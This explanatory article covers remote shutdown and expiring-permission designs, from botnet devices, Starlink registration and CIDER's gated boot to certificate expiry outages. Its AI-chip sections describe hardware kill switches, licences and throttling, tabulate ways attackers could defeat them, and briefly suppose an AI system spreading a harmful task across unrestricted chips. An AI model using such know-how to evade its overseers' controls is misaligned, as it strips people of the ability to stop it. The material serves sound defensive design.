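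Many owners of devices in one of the largest recent botnets (networks of hacked devices) have a reason to leave them connected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the Aisuru botnet used an estimated 300,000 hacked devices and drew most of its attack capacity from those on US internet providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. One attack reached nearly 30 trillion bits per second, or about 100 megabits per second per device if all of them contributed equally. In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, a NANOG thread that Smith (2026) started, small providers complained that the hacked devices were often television boxes that stream pirated channels. Customers refused to unplug them and suspected the provider of trying to sell them cable.

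Jon Lewis, an engineer at the US provider Blue Stream Fiber, said in the same thread that he had logged in to one infected customer's router and traced the traffic to one MAC address. The address belonged to a Chinese company he had never heard of, so he still didn't know what the device was. He could have blocked it at the router and waited for the customer to notice what had stopped working, but he wondered how the customer would then clean it and what would stop it from catching the malware again.

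The engineers disagreed about whether providers can spot such devices. Mel Beckman argued that each device sends what looks like normal web traffic, and that only companies that watch many networks at once can recognise the attack. William Herrin replied that a provider needs to catch only one thing the attacker failed to hide. Herrin is probably right about devices that also send spam or guess passwords, which Lewis had seen on his network. To find the others, providers depend on outside reports such as Shadowserver's.

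Outside reports of infected devices can lead a provider to the wrong home, because customers' IP addresses change and many providers put a large number of customers behind one shared address. To tell whose device it was, the provider needs the report to include an exact time and a port number, which distinguishes one connection from the others at that address. Without these, the provider must either do nothing or cut off people who have no infected device.

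Lewis was trying out a more selective method, which blocks the servers that control a botnet and leaves customers' connections alone. It relies on a list of known control servers from the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus. He found that it clearly helped but didn't solve the whole problem. It can't block a server that isn't on the list yet, and some devices can pass messages to one another without any server.

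### An approved list of satellite terminals

A satellite operator can identify each terminal and knows roughly where it is. In early 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, used this information against Russian forces. The Russians had obtained Starlink terminals despite sanctions, used them at the front and had begun mounting them on attack drones, which pilots could then steer from very far away. Ukraine's own army depended on Starlink in the same places, so SpaceX could not simply switch off the service there.

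SpaceX first cut off terminals that moved faster than about 75 km/h. A speed limit is quick to introduce, but it also disconnects Ukrainian drones and trains moving that fast. In February, Ukraine required owners to register their terminals with the government, and SpaceX disconnected unregistered terminals in the country. Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers reported serious disruption to Russian communications. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection. Volunteers had bought many of their terminals privately, and not every unit had submitted its terminals' numbers in time.

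An approved list blocks Russian replacement terminals from the start. If SpaceX had used a list of banned terminals instead, it would have had to find each Russian one, and every replacement would have worked until it was found too. But an approved list requires legitimate users to register, and they lose service if they register late or make a mistake, which is dangerous for an army at war. A designer could reduce the danger by running the list for a few weeks without enforcing it, to see who would lose service, though this also gives the other side time to prepare.

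People can get around an approved list by having someone else register the terminal. Ukrainian officials soon warned that Russians were paying or pressuring Ukrainians to do this. SpaceX can check that a terminal is on the list, but not who is using it. A registered terminal that appears behind Russian lines is still suspicious, so the operator needs to keep checking locations after registration.

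### Switching off mobile internet for a whole region

Mobile operators identify a subscriber by the SIM card and the handset by a separate number, the IMEI. Blocking the SIM is easy, but the user can insert another. An IMEI block applies to the handset whichever SIM it uses, and operators share lists of stolen phones so that the block works on more than one network. However, people can rewrite the IMEI on some equipment. If a thief copies the IMEI of someone else's phone, blocking that number may cut off both phones.

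Neither method works well against a drone that carries a new SIM and flies for only a few hours. Such a drone can send video and receive commands over the ordinary phone network, where its traffic looks much like any other customer's. Since May 2025, Russian authorities have responded by having operators switch off mobile internet across whole regions, sometimes for days. Card payments, taxi apps, online maps and banking apps stopped working for millions of people. Alarms, payment terminals and other devices with a SIM also lose their data connection.

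Russia then tried to narrow the cuts. In September 2025 the government announced a list of approved websites and apps that would keep working during a shutdown. This helps people order a taxi, but the government decides which services stay online, and smaller businesses that aren't on the list lose their customers whenever the network goes down.

In the autumn, operators also began blocking data and text messages for 24 hours on SIM cards that had returned from abroad or had been inactive for some time. The purpose was to catch SIMs brought into the country for drones. The rule also affected travellers, and people near the border whose phones had briefly connected to a foreign network. Subscribers could end the block early by proving they were human, for example by solving a picture puzzle. An electricity meter that sends one reading a week could also look inactive, and it cannot solve a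 puzzle. Operators would have to exempt such devices, and then a drone could use one of the exempt SIMs.

It is hard to say how many drones the cuts have stopped. Many long-range drones follow a route set before take-off, using satellite navigation or their own motion sensors, and need no phone signal. Attacks on Russia have continued during the shutdowns. Cutting the connection can prevent a pilot from steering a drone towards a new target, but also from calling off an attack.

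## Making a device stop when its own software is compromised

An intruder who controls a device's software can make the device ignore a stop command and falsely report that it has stopped. The mechanism that enforces the stop must therefore be one that this software cannot change or block, which in practice means separate hardware or code that runs before the intruder's code can.

Servers in data centres already have a small second processor, with its own operating system and network connection, that lets an administrator reinstall a server's software whatever state the server is in. Such a processor costs too much for a smart lock or an air-quality sensor. Xu, Huber and colleagues describe a cheaper system called CIDER in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, presented it in 2019 with working versions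 on three ordinary circuit boards.

### Choosing what a hacked device runs

With CIDER, an administrator can use a server, or "hub", to make a device run any code within a fixed time, even if an intruder has complete control of the firmware (the built-in software that operates the device). Xu and colleagues call this "dominance". For a city's traffic lights, the time limit might be an hour, and the code might be repaired firmware or a simple program that flashes the lights red. The administrator can therefore choose the safe state after an attack has begun, when someone may know what went wrong.

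Dominance requires two mechanisms. "Gated boot" checks the firmware whenever the device starts and replaces it if the hub does not approve it. A reset trigger forces the device to restart, because an intruder would otherwise delay the restart for as long as possible.

CIDER's checking code runs first after a reset, then gives the firmware control of the whole device until the next reset, so the two never run at the same time. Many processors can run trusted and untrusted programs side by side with a barrier between them, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such barriers.

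While the firmware runs, hardware latches protect CIDER. A latch is a lock that software can close but only a reset can open. One kind blocks writing, so the firmware cannot alter CIDER's code. Another blocks both reading and writing, which hides the device's secret key. An intruder can open the latches by resetting the device, but CIDER then runs before any of the intruder's code.

In its simplest form, gated boot has five steps:

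1. CIDER reads the device's secret, derives signing keys from it and latches the secret so that no later program can read it.
2. It computes a hash of the stored firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. It obtains a nonce from the hub and sends back the hash and the nonce, signed with the device's key.
4. If the hub approves the firmware, it returns a signed "OK". CIDER closes the remaining latches, starts the countdown to the next reset and hands over to the firmware.
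5. If the hub does not approve, it names a replacement, which CIDER downloads and installs.

Ordinary secure boot refuses to start unrecognised firmware, which can leave the device useless until a technician arrives. CIDER's hash check covers only the first program that the firmware loads, so that program has to check the rest, as some Linux-based systems can.

Contacting the hub at every start would be slow, so the firmware can collect a "boot ticket" while the device is running normally. The ticket lets the unaltered firmware start once without contacting the hub. However, an intruder who already has a ticket can survive one more restart.

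### One ticket from request to expiry

The reset trigger is an authenticated watchdog timer. It has three functions:

- `AWDT_Init(T, K)` starts a countdown of T seconds and stores K, the hub's public key. Nothing can call it again until the next reset.
- `AWDT_GetNonce` returns a fresh nonce.
- `AWDT_PutTicket` gives the timer a "deferral ticket", which contains the nonce, a number of extra seconds and the hub's signature.

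Suppose a traffic-light controller starts at 9 am on Monday with a one-day countdown, and its firmware requests a four-hour extension every four hours. At 1 pm:

1. The firmware calls `AWDT_GetNonce`.
2. It signs a request containing the nonce, using a key that CIDER gave it at start-up, and sends this to the hub with proof of which device it is on and which firmware CIDER started.
3. The hub checks both. If they are acceptable, it signs a ticket for four hours. Fetching a ticket took 0.64 seconds on average in the researchers' measurements, though this varied a lot.
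4. The firmware passes the ticket to the timer with `AWDT_PutTicket`.
5. The timer checks the nonce and the signature. Both are correct, so it moves the reset from 9 am to 1 pm on Tuesday.

The firmware only carries messages. An intruder who controls it can throw tickets away, which only brings the reset forward.

However, the intruder can keep requesting genuine tickets. The hub approves requests based on the device's identity and the firmware that CIDER found at start-up. Someone who broke in later without altering the stored firmware still has the approved version's key and will pass. The administrator therefore has to discover the intrusion some other way and tell the hub to stop approving that device or firmware version.

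If the administrator does this by 5 pm on Monday, when the next request arrives, the hub could issue a shorter ticket so that the controller can restart at a quiet time. Uncompromised firmware can track when the reset is due and put the lights into a safe state first. An intruder's firmware probably won't do so, in which case the reset is as abrupt as a power cut.

If the hub refuses altogether, the countdown ends at 1 pm on Tuesday. The timer sends a signal down a wire to the main board's reset pin, and CIDER takes over. If the controller has an unused boot ticket and the stored firmware is unchanged, the vulnerable firmware starts again with another one-day countdown. The firmware then loses control at 1 pm on Wednesday, 44 hours after the refusal. A shorter countdown reduces this delay but makes the device more sensitive to outages.

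Without a valid boot ticket, CIDER starts a separate recovery program, which contains the networking code. This program requests new firmware from the hub, saves it and resets the device. CIDER then checks the hub's signature and installs the firmware.

Networking code is large and exposed to attack, so CIDER treats the recovery program as untrusted too. Before running it, CIDER closes the latches and sets a much shorter countdown, of seconds to minutes. An attacker who found a flaw in the recovery program could control the device only until the next reset, but might get back in after each one. The internet provider would then have to block the attack long enough for CIDER to fetch a repaired version.

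### What it cost on three boards

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the board | About $240 | About $35, plus $120 for a connector board | About $15 |
| Processor | Four cores, 1 GHz | Four cores, 1.2 GHz | One core, 80 MHz |
| Start-up without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start-up with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
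| Start-up without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
| Start-up with a small firmware update | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |
| Slowdown with a ticket every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| Slowdown with a ticket every five minutes | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

The slowdown while running is tiny. On the two larger boards, the researchers made the test programs share one processor core with the ticket software, which probably exaggerates the slowdown.

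The cheapest board took more than four seconds to start up, instead of a hundredth of a second, because its slow processor has to do the cryptography. This delay hardly matters for an air-quality sensor that restarts once a month, but it could be a nuisance in a machine that has to recover immediately from a flicker in the power supply.

No existing microcontroller had an authenticated watchdog timer, so the researchers built one from a second small board wired to the first. The chip on that second board costs less than $3 in bulk, and they estimate simpler parts would bring this below $1. That is 7% to 20% of the price of a $15 board. The Raspberry Pi also needed a $2.09 security chip to protect its secret key. They also built a software version that needs no extra chip, but it relies on the kind of barrier between running programs that the rest of CIDER avoids.

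Two of the boards had faults in their reset wiring. On the Raspberry Pi, the storage chip received no reset signal, so its write protection stayed on even after a restart and CIDER could not have installed an update. The researchers fixed this by soldering on a wire. On the HummingBoard, any program could remove the protection by resetting the storage chip separately, so the researchers had to add a lock that opens with a secret number. Anyone copying the design would need to check for both problems.

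CIDER's code on the device is about 23,000 lines, much of it ordinary drivers and networking code. The timer's logic takes only 200 lines. Messages from outside reach very little of the start-up code before it checks their signatures, and the 3,600-line cryptography library that does the checking has a mathematical proof of correctness.

The researchers also ran six kinds of firmware with CIDER, first for a few minutes with a ticket every 15 seconds and then for a day with one every four hours, and everything worked normally. They did not report a trial against a live attacker or on a large fleet, so the case for CIDER's security rests mostly on its design.

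### Where the assumptions could fail

CIDER relies on the hub being secure. Anyone who takes over the hub or steals its signing key can force any code onto every device, and the harm they could do increases with how well CIDER works.

CIDER also assumes that attackers have no physical access. Someone who cut the wire between the external timer and the reset pin could run the device indefinitely without tickets. That risk may be acceptable in a locked lift motor room, but it is more worrying in a traffic-light cabinet on a street corner. CIDER is also not meant to control a device whose owner wants to defeat it.

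The third assumption is that nobody can block communication indefinitely. Xu and colleagues cite a Symantec finding that fewer than 1% of flooding attacks of one type lasted more than 24 hours. That figure is from 2015 and doesn't cover other causes of a lost connection. Russia's regional mobile shutdowns sometimes lasted for days, and a device that connected only through a SIM card could not have reached its hub during them.

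A long blockage doesn't let the intruder stay, because the timer still expires and each boot ticket works only once. But it can keep the device out of service, since CIDER can neither approve the old firmware nor fetch a replacement. An attacker who floods the hub for long enough could therefore stop a whole fleet without hacking any device.

### Safe-mode firmware

A sensor that only sends readings to the hub is useless offline, so making it wait for the connection to return does little harm. A lift is still useful offline. For such devices, Xu and colleagues suggest storing a second, simpler program behind a latch that blocks writing. If CIDER cannot reach the hub, it starts this safe-mode firmware, which operates the lift but leaves the network hardware off, so passengers can still use the lift and a remote intruder cannot get in. After a while the device resets and CIDER tries to reach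 the hub again.

Safe mode could also solve a problem with hacked inverters, which may keep running with dangerous settings after they lose their connection. An inverter's safe-mode program could supply the house within fixed voltage limits and export no power to the grid. An intruder could not change those limits if they were part of the protected program.

The manufacturer has to write and test a safe-mode program for each product, and nobody can monitor the device while that program runs. An attacker who blocks the network can also force healthy devices into safe mode, so users must be able to tolerate it for days. Xu and colleagues report no tests that used a safe-mode program. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber and colleagues later applied CIDER's approach without an external timer.

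### Licences for AI chips

The owner of an AI chip may be the person a switch is meant to stop. A smuggler can take a chip apart in a laboratory, so CIDER's assumption that attackers lack physical access does not hold in such cases.

Most proposals rely on permission that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a licence unlocks a certain amount of computing. When the chip has used this up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips with such licences in 2024. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the think tank says that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

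Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, it would last

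10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days.

The firmware accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the identity number matches, the allowance is reasonable and the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. This last check prevents an owner from using a licence twice, and the chip needs to store only one number to perform it. Switching the chip off wastes the rest of the current licence.

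The chip needs to store that number in memory its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one licence every 18 days over five years. A regulator that wanted to cut a chip off within a day or two would need another method. For example, the chip could generate a nonce each time it starts and wait for a fresh licence.

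A firmware lock also fails if the device runs any properly signed firmware without a working lock. Chips can block a return to older versions, but this doesn't help if the manufacturer signs a faulty new one. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021. It had limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then released a driver that removed the limit from one model.

An owner could also save up licences and keep the chip running after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could make this harder by demanding signed proof that the chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

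Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip lists verified firmware and protection against reverting to older versions, so Petrie thought the H100 could probably support licensing. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Both estimates are rough because the chip's internal details aren't public. Firmware-based licensing is also vulnerable to physical attacks, for example on the wires that carry the usage count. Petrie hoped such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

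### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie published a more robust design in 2025. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip and gives each one a task the chip needs to function. For example, a block might send data left if an address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. When the block's usage allowance runs out, it stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

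To renew the allowance, a block generates a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the licence issuer, which returns licences that each work for only one nonce. The owner can't cheat when passing on these messages, much as CIDER's firmware can't forge the tickets it carries. Unlike CIDER, which can repair a device when its time runs out, a security block can only halt, and it counts operations rather than time.

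The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. For 10,000 blocks,

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors,

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip.

This counts transistors rather than measuring area, and leaves out the wiring between blocks. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

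The number of messages is a more serious concern. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kB per renewal. Petrie's figure is about 10 kB, enough for roughly 600 blocks, and he notes that even this may worry operators who keep a data centre off the internet to prevent leaks. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed twice a day, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion licences daily, or about 230,000 per second. Computers can do that, but it is a heavy load for a key that Petrie wants to keep inside specialised secure hardware.

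His goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so cracking a single chip in a laboratory would not count as a failure. The main adversary he has in mind is a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars. A more ambitious version of the goal includes governments as adversaries.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the blocks | Writes programs that use only parts of the chip without a block | Check the layout so that every path passes through several blocks |
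| Glitching | Disturbs the voltage or fires a laser so that a block skips its check | Check at random moments, and reset the allowance if a detector notices interference |
| Editing the circuit | Cuts or joins microscopic wires with a beam of ions | Place security transistors beside the logic they control, so that a slip ruins the chip, and keep duplicate counters |
| Predicting the nonces | Biases the random number generator so that an old licence works again | Combine several random sources, or use a permanent counter |
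| Sabotage during production | Adds a hidden way round the blocks | Audit the design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Works out the private key, perhaps with a quantum computer | Mix blocks that use different methods |

Numbers help greatly against attacks that have to succeed block by block. Suppose a laser attack worked on 99% of blocks. The chance of beating all of 1,000 blocks would be

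0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

But this assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in the signature circuit would be in every copy, so an attacker who found it could open them all.

The attacker also might not need to defeat every block. Manufacturers routinely sell large chips with a few faulty cores switched off. If an owner could also switch off the parts that remain locked, defeating 90% of the blocks might leave a useful chip. Whether this would work depends on where the blocks are, which is a reason to put many of them on the routes that all cores share.

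Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block so that an attacker cannot unlock the whole chip through one flaw. One kind replaces random nonces with a counter and would need about 2,000 fuse-like bits for five years of daily licences. Another replaces signatures with a shared secret key. Quantum computers threaten this kind less, but an attacker could try to extract the key.

The oddest kind uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce specifies 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know up to half the secret and would have to guess around 25 bits. At one guess per second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations takes a little over a year if the block keeps requesting the same 50 bits. This would be safer than picking new bits after each wrong answer, because some of the new requests will happen to be easy. With new bits each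 time, the average chance per guess is 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the attacker can expect to succeed in about three weeks.

Xu and colleagues measured CIDER's start-up times on working boards, but Petrie's 0.5% figure is untested because his design exists only on paper. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls it the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch, but describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. Petrie warns that new hardware takes years to design and make, and that replacing the hardware already in use takes even longer. He would also need the help of leading chip designers, and Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches in its chips.

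### Prototypes and simulations

Some parts of related systems already work. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept that runs an AI model inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The model's owner can lease it to someone else and still switch it off on that person's machine. The institute says the prototype is not necessarily ready for use, partly because it runs on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI.

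In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis from April 2026, Forzani got closer to a switch inside an AI chip. He wrote and tested circuit descriptions from which engineers can produce a chip, for two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. His circuit scans data on its way to memory for a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. If the message passes a secret-key check and its counter shows it is new, the circuit slows or disables the processor. Neither the model nor the operating system has a software interface for turning the circuit off.

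Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at 1 GHz. Forzani estimates that the circuit takes up less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. A millionth of an H100's transistors is 80,000, the same number as in two of Petrie's blocks.

The saving comes partly from a narrower aim. Forzani's switch is a single circuit that defends against software, while Petrie's blocks must also withstand an owner who tampers with them using an ion beam. Forzani's circuit stores a secret key that a physical attacker might extract. It also waits for a stop command, so the chip keeps running if someone blocks the message. Forzani tried to prevent blocking by hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that statistical analysis of the text could pick them out. The processor's activity while decoding them was also recognisable.

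Cutting off a chip completely can be too drastic when the evidence of an attack is weak. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) suggest slowing it down instead, by restricting its access to its own memory. They simulated this on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip. Making one layer of memory respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which a language model wrote its answer by 80%, but hardly affected how fast it read the question. Shrinking the same memory to an eighth of its size slowed the reading but hardly affected the writing. An operator would have to combine restrictions to slow both. Most of the six unrelated programs they tested slowed down far less than the language model.

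The restrictions take full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. The slowdown gives people more time to investigate, but a harmful task that would have taken an hour at full speed still finishes in about five hours, and could finish sooner if the AI system can spread the work over unrestricted chips. Ma and colleagues assume that no attacker can alter the chip's circuits, and they rely on other systems to detect dangerous behaviour.

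## Setting how long permission lasts

The length of an expiring permission determines how long a hacked device can keep running and how long a healthy one can work through an outage, and a designer can calculate both. Licences for AI chips would last for days, while a crane with a wireless remote stops soon after it loses the signal.

### Two timing rules

With a stop command, the delay between the start of an intrusion and the stop is

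time to stop = detect + decide + deliver + enforce.

If an operator takes two hours to notice an intrusion and one hour to decide to shut the device down, and the order takes a few seconds to arrive and take effect, the device stops about three hours after the intrusion begins. If the intruder blocks the order, the device could keep running indefinitely.

An expiring permission of length L ends at most L after the last renewal, plus any error in the device's clock. Somebody still has to detect the intrusion and decide to refuse the next renewal, just as CIDER's hub keeps signing deferral tickets until its administrator tells it to stop. In the worst case the device renewed just before that decision, so

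time to stop ≤ detect + decide + L + clock error.

With L = 24 hours, the same operator would have to wait up to 27 hours, but the intruder can't extend the wait by blocking messages.

Because permission expires, an outage that blocks renewal can stop healthy devices. Suppose permission lasts L hours and a device renews it every R hours. In the worst case, an outage begins just before a renewal, when the device has L − R hours left. The device therefore survives any outage shorter than L − R hours.

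If permission lasts 24 hours (L = 24) and a device renews it every 6 hours (R = 6), the device stops within 24 hours of its last renewal and keeps running through outages of under 18 hours. A decision to refuse renewal takes effect 18 to 24 hours later, or 21 hours later on average if the decision comes at a random point in the cycle.

The 18-hour figure is based on a device that retries every few minutes after a failed renewal. If it tries only once every six hours, its last useful attempt is at hour 18, and an outage of just over 12 hours can stop it.

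If permission lasts one hour (L = 1 hour), the device has to renew it more often than once an hour. If it renews every 15 minutes, it can keep running through any outage shorter than 45 minutes.

| Length of permission (L) | Renewal (R) | Longest run after a refusal | Outages it survives | Renewals for a million devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 1 hour | Under 45 minutes | About 1,100 per second |
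| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | Under 18 hours | About 46 per second |
| 7 days | Every 2 days | 7 days | Under 5 days | About 6 per second |
| 47 days | Every 31 days | 47 days | Under 16 days | About 1 every 3 seconds |

One-day permission suits a traffic-light controller or a building's heating, because people rely on these all the time and an intruder can usually do only limited harm with them in a day. One-hour permission suits a machine that could do serious harm quickly, has a dependable wired connection and can stand idle without endangering anyone, such as a factory robot or a laboratory's DNA synthesiser. A battery-powered meter that turns on its radio once a week needs permission that lasts several weeks.

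The right length also depends on what happens when permission expires. Permission can be short for Victoria's inverters because the household loses only its exports. A hire scooter could check its permission only at the start of each ride, so that expiry never stops it mid-ride.

A designer can also combine a stop command with expiring permission. The command works within seconds when the network is healthy, and the expiry limits the damage when someone blocks the command. Since the expiry is only a backup, L can be longer, which makes accidental stops rarer.

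Clock drift hardly matters over a day, since a cheap quartz clock might be off by 50 parts per million, or about four seconds in 24 hours. Bigger dangers are that an intruder sets the clock back or that the device loses the date when its power fails. A hardware timer that counts elapsed time, like CIDER's, avoids both problems while it has power. But certificates contain calendar dates, so a device that uses them needs a trustworthy source for the date.

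### Withdrawing a certificate early

A certificate grants permission until its expiry date, which is often months or years away. If a thief copies its private key, the issuing authority needs a way to revoke the certificate without waiting for it to expire.

A revocation takes effect on a device only after the device fetches an updated revocation list. If the authority publishes a new list every day and a device keeps each copy for a week, the device could accept a revoked certificate for up to eight days. An attacker who blocks the download can extend this period indefinitely unless the device rejects old lists, but then the device will also stop during a long outage.

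An online status check is quicker. The device queries the authority about one certificate when it needs to rely on it, usually through a protocol called OCSP. If no answer comes, browsers have usually carried on as if the certificate were valid. But a thief with a stolen certificate generally has to intercept the victim's traffic to use it, and anyone who can do that can probably block the answer too, which would make the check useless against the attack it is meant to stop.

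Refusing to connect without an answer would fix this, but it would in effect set L close to zero, so a failure at the authority would cut off every website or device that uses its certificates.

*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* describes how browsers treated revocation as advisory, although the original design assumed that they would obey it. In 2015 researchers led by Yabing Liu tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many, including all those with mobile browsers, didn't check for revocation. Browsers have changed a lot since then, but other software has been slow to follow. According to *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (Pogorelec, 2026), curl, a common program for fetching data over a network, started refusing revoked certificates only in Ubuntu 26.10, a version of the Linux operating system from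 late 2026. Support in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many connected devices use, is due in Ubuntu 27.04.

The web's main response has been to shorten certificate lifetimes. Since March 2026, a new certificate for a public website can last at most 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (TechTarget, *TLS certificate lifetime changes*). Branscombe (2026), in *The cross-functional communication required to deal with short certificate lifecycles*, says the industry has given up on revocation because nobody has solved it. That is a little too strong, given Ubuntu's new checks, but 47 days is still a long time for a thief to have a working certificate. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects lifetimes to keep falling.

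Replacing certificates by hand every month is tedious, so servers increasingly renew them automatically through a protocol called ACME. An extension lets the certificate authority tell servers to renew early, for example when it discovers a mistake in certificates it has issued. The servers can then install replacements before the authority revokes the old ones.

Certificate renewals already go wrong often. In a 2025 CyberArk survey cited by TechTarget, 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year. CyberArk sells certificate management tools and benefits from a high number, but the survey also predates the shorter limits. More frequent renewals create more chances to fail, but they also force organisations to automate the job, and somebody notices a broken process within weeks rather than years.

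These limits cover certificates for public websites. A manufacturer that runs its own certificate authority for its devices can choose any length, and some have chosen ten years or more. This avoids frequent renewals, but the manufacturer may forget that the certificate expires.

### Permissions that lapsed by mistake

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside Ericsson software that mobile networks use to manage phones' data connections, and the software failed. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, found that the failure affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of smaller companies that used its network. The outage lasted almost 23 hours.

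In Japan, SoftBank detected the same fault in all its Ericsson packet switches at 1:39 pm, nine minutes after the certificate expired. Its 4G service was down nationwide until 6:04 pm. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), the software failed simultaneously at carriers in 11 other countries.

Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program, and O2 didn't know this was a risk. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and that its tests weren't designed to catch such an error. But SoftBank had been running the software for only nine months, so a test with the clock set a year ahead would probably have revealed the problem. Ericsson was in a good position to run one.

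Limoncelli (2018), in *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, objects to blaming the certificate alone and lists several contributing causes, including that nobody monitored the expiry date and that people renew certificates too rarely to be good at it.

O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes but needed around 12 hours to find a fix that worked. It then restored service gradually, because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network. SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version of the software. Devices that block older versions for security, as some AI chips do, can't be repaired this way, so their designers need another way to recover from a faulty certificate.

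The O2 outage is also a good test of the 24-hour permission. O2 restored 2G and 3G data services after 17 hours, so a device that used them and renewed every six hours would have kept working, with at least an hour of permission left. 4G began to return after 19 hours and was fully back after nearly 23. If renewals were spread evenly over time, about a sixth of 4G-only devices on the same schedule would have stopped before 4G began to return, and nearly four-fifths by the time it was fully back. Devices with a one-hour permission would all have stopped by 5:30 am.

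Even a long permission fails if nobody renews it. On 9 March 2025, many second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audios, small Google devices that play video or music from a phone, stopped working. Owners saw a message that the device was untrusted. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) traces the failure to the expiry of an intermediate certificate authority after ten years. Such an authority signs the certificates of individual devices, and when its own certificate expires, all of theirs fail too.

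Google didn't publish the number of affected devices. In posts on its support forum, Google (2025) acknowledged the problem on 10 March, said the next day that it had found the cause, and began sending out a repair on 13 March. It declared the problem fixed on 17 March, eight days after the expiry.

Owners who had tried a factory reset had to wait longer for the repair. A reset erases the Wi-Fi password, so the Chromecast could not go online to download the repair, and the phone app would not set it up again. Google also had to change the app, and finished sending out the new version on 20 March. Google's first post had told people not to reset their devices, but many probably already had, since a reset is a standard remedy for a device that stops working.

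Bitdefender reported that the repair moved the devices to a new certificate authority that expires in 2045. Google will have to keep track of that date for about 20 years.

In both cases, nobody had renewed the certificate before it expired. In the formula, R had grown to equal L, which leaves no time to deal with a failure. With L = 24 and R = 6, a healthy device always has at least 18 hours left. An operator can set an alarm for any device that falls below that and still have most of a day to fix the problem.

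Spreading out expiry dates would help too. If a manufacturer gives each batch of devices its own intermediate certificate authority, with expiry dates a month apart, a forgotten renewal stops only one batch and alerts the manufacturer before the others expire. A device with an expired certificate must also still be able to fetch a new one. Chromecasts that had kept their Wi-Fi settings could do this, but those their owners had reset could not.

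### When the manufacturer closes

When a manufacturer shuts down, devices that need it to renew their permission stop working even if nothing is wrong with them, and the rest usually get no more security updates. Many devices fall between these two groups because they need no formal permission to run but depend on the manufacturer's server for most of what they do.

Insteon, an American maker of smart-home equipment, turned off its servers without notice in April 2022. Its app stopped working, but wall switches could still control the lights they were linked to. A group of customers bought the business and restored the service that June.

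In February 2025, Humane sold most of its assets to HP and gave customers who owned its AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant, ten days' notice that it would shut down the servers. After the shutdown, the Pin could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Humane said that offline functions such as checking the battery level would still work, and it offered refunds only to recent buyers.

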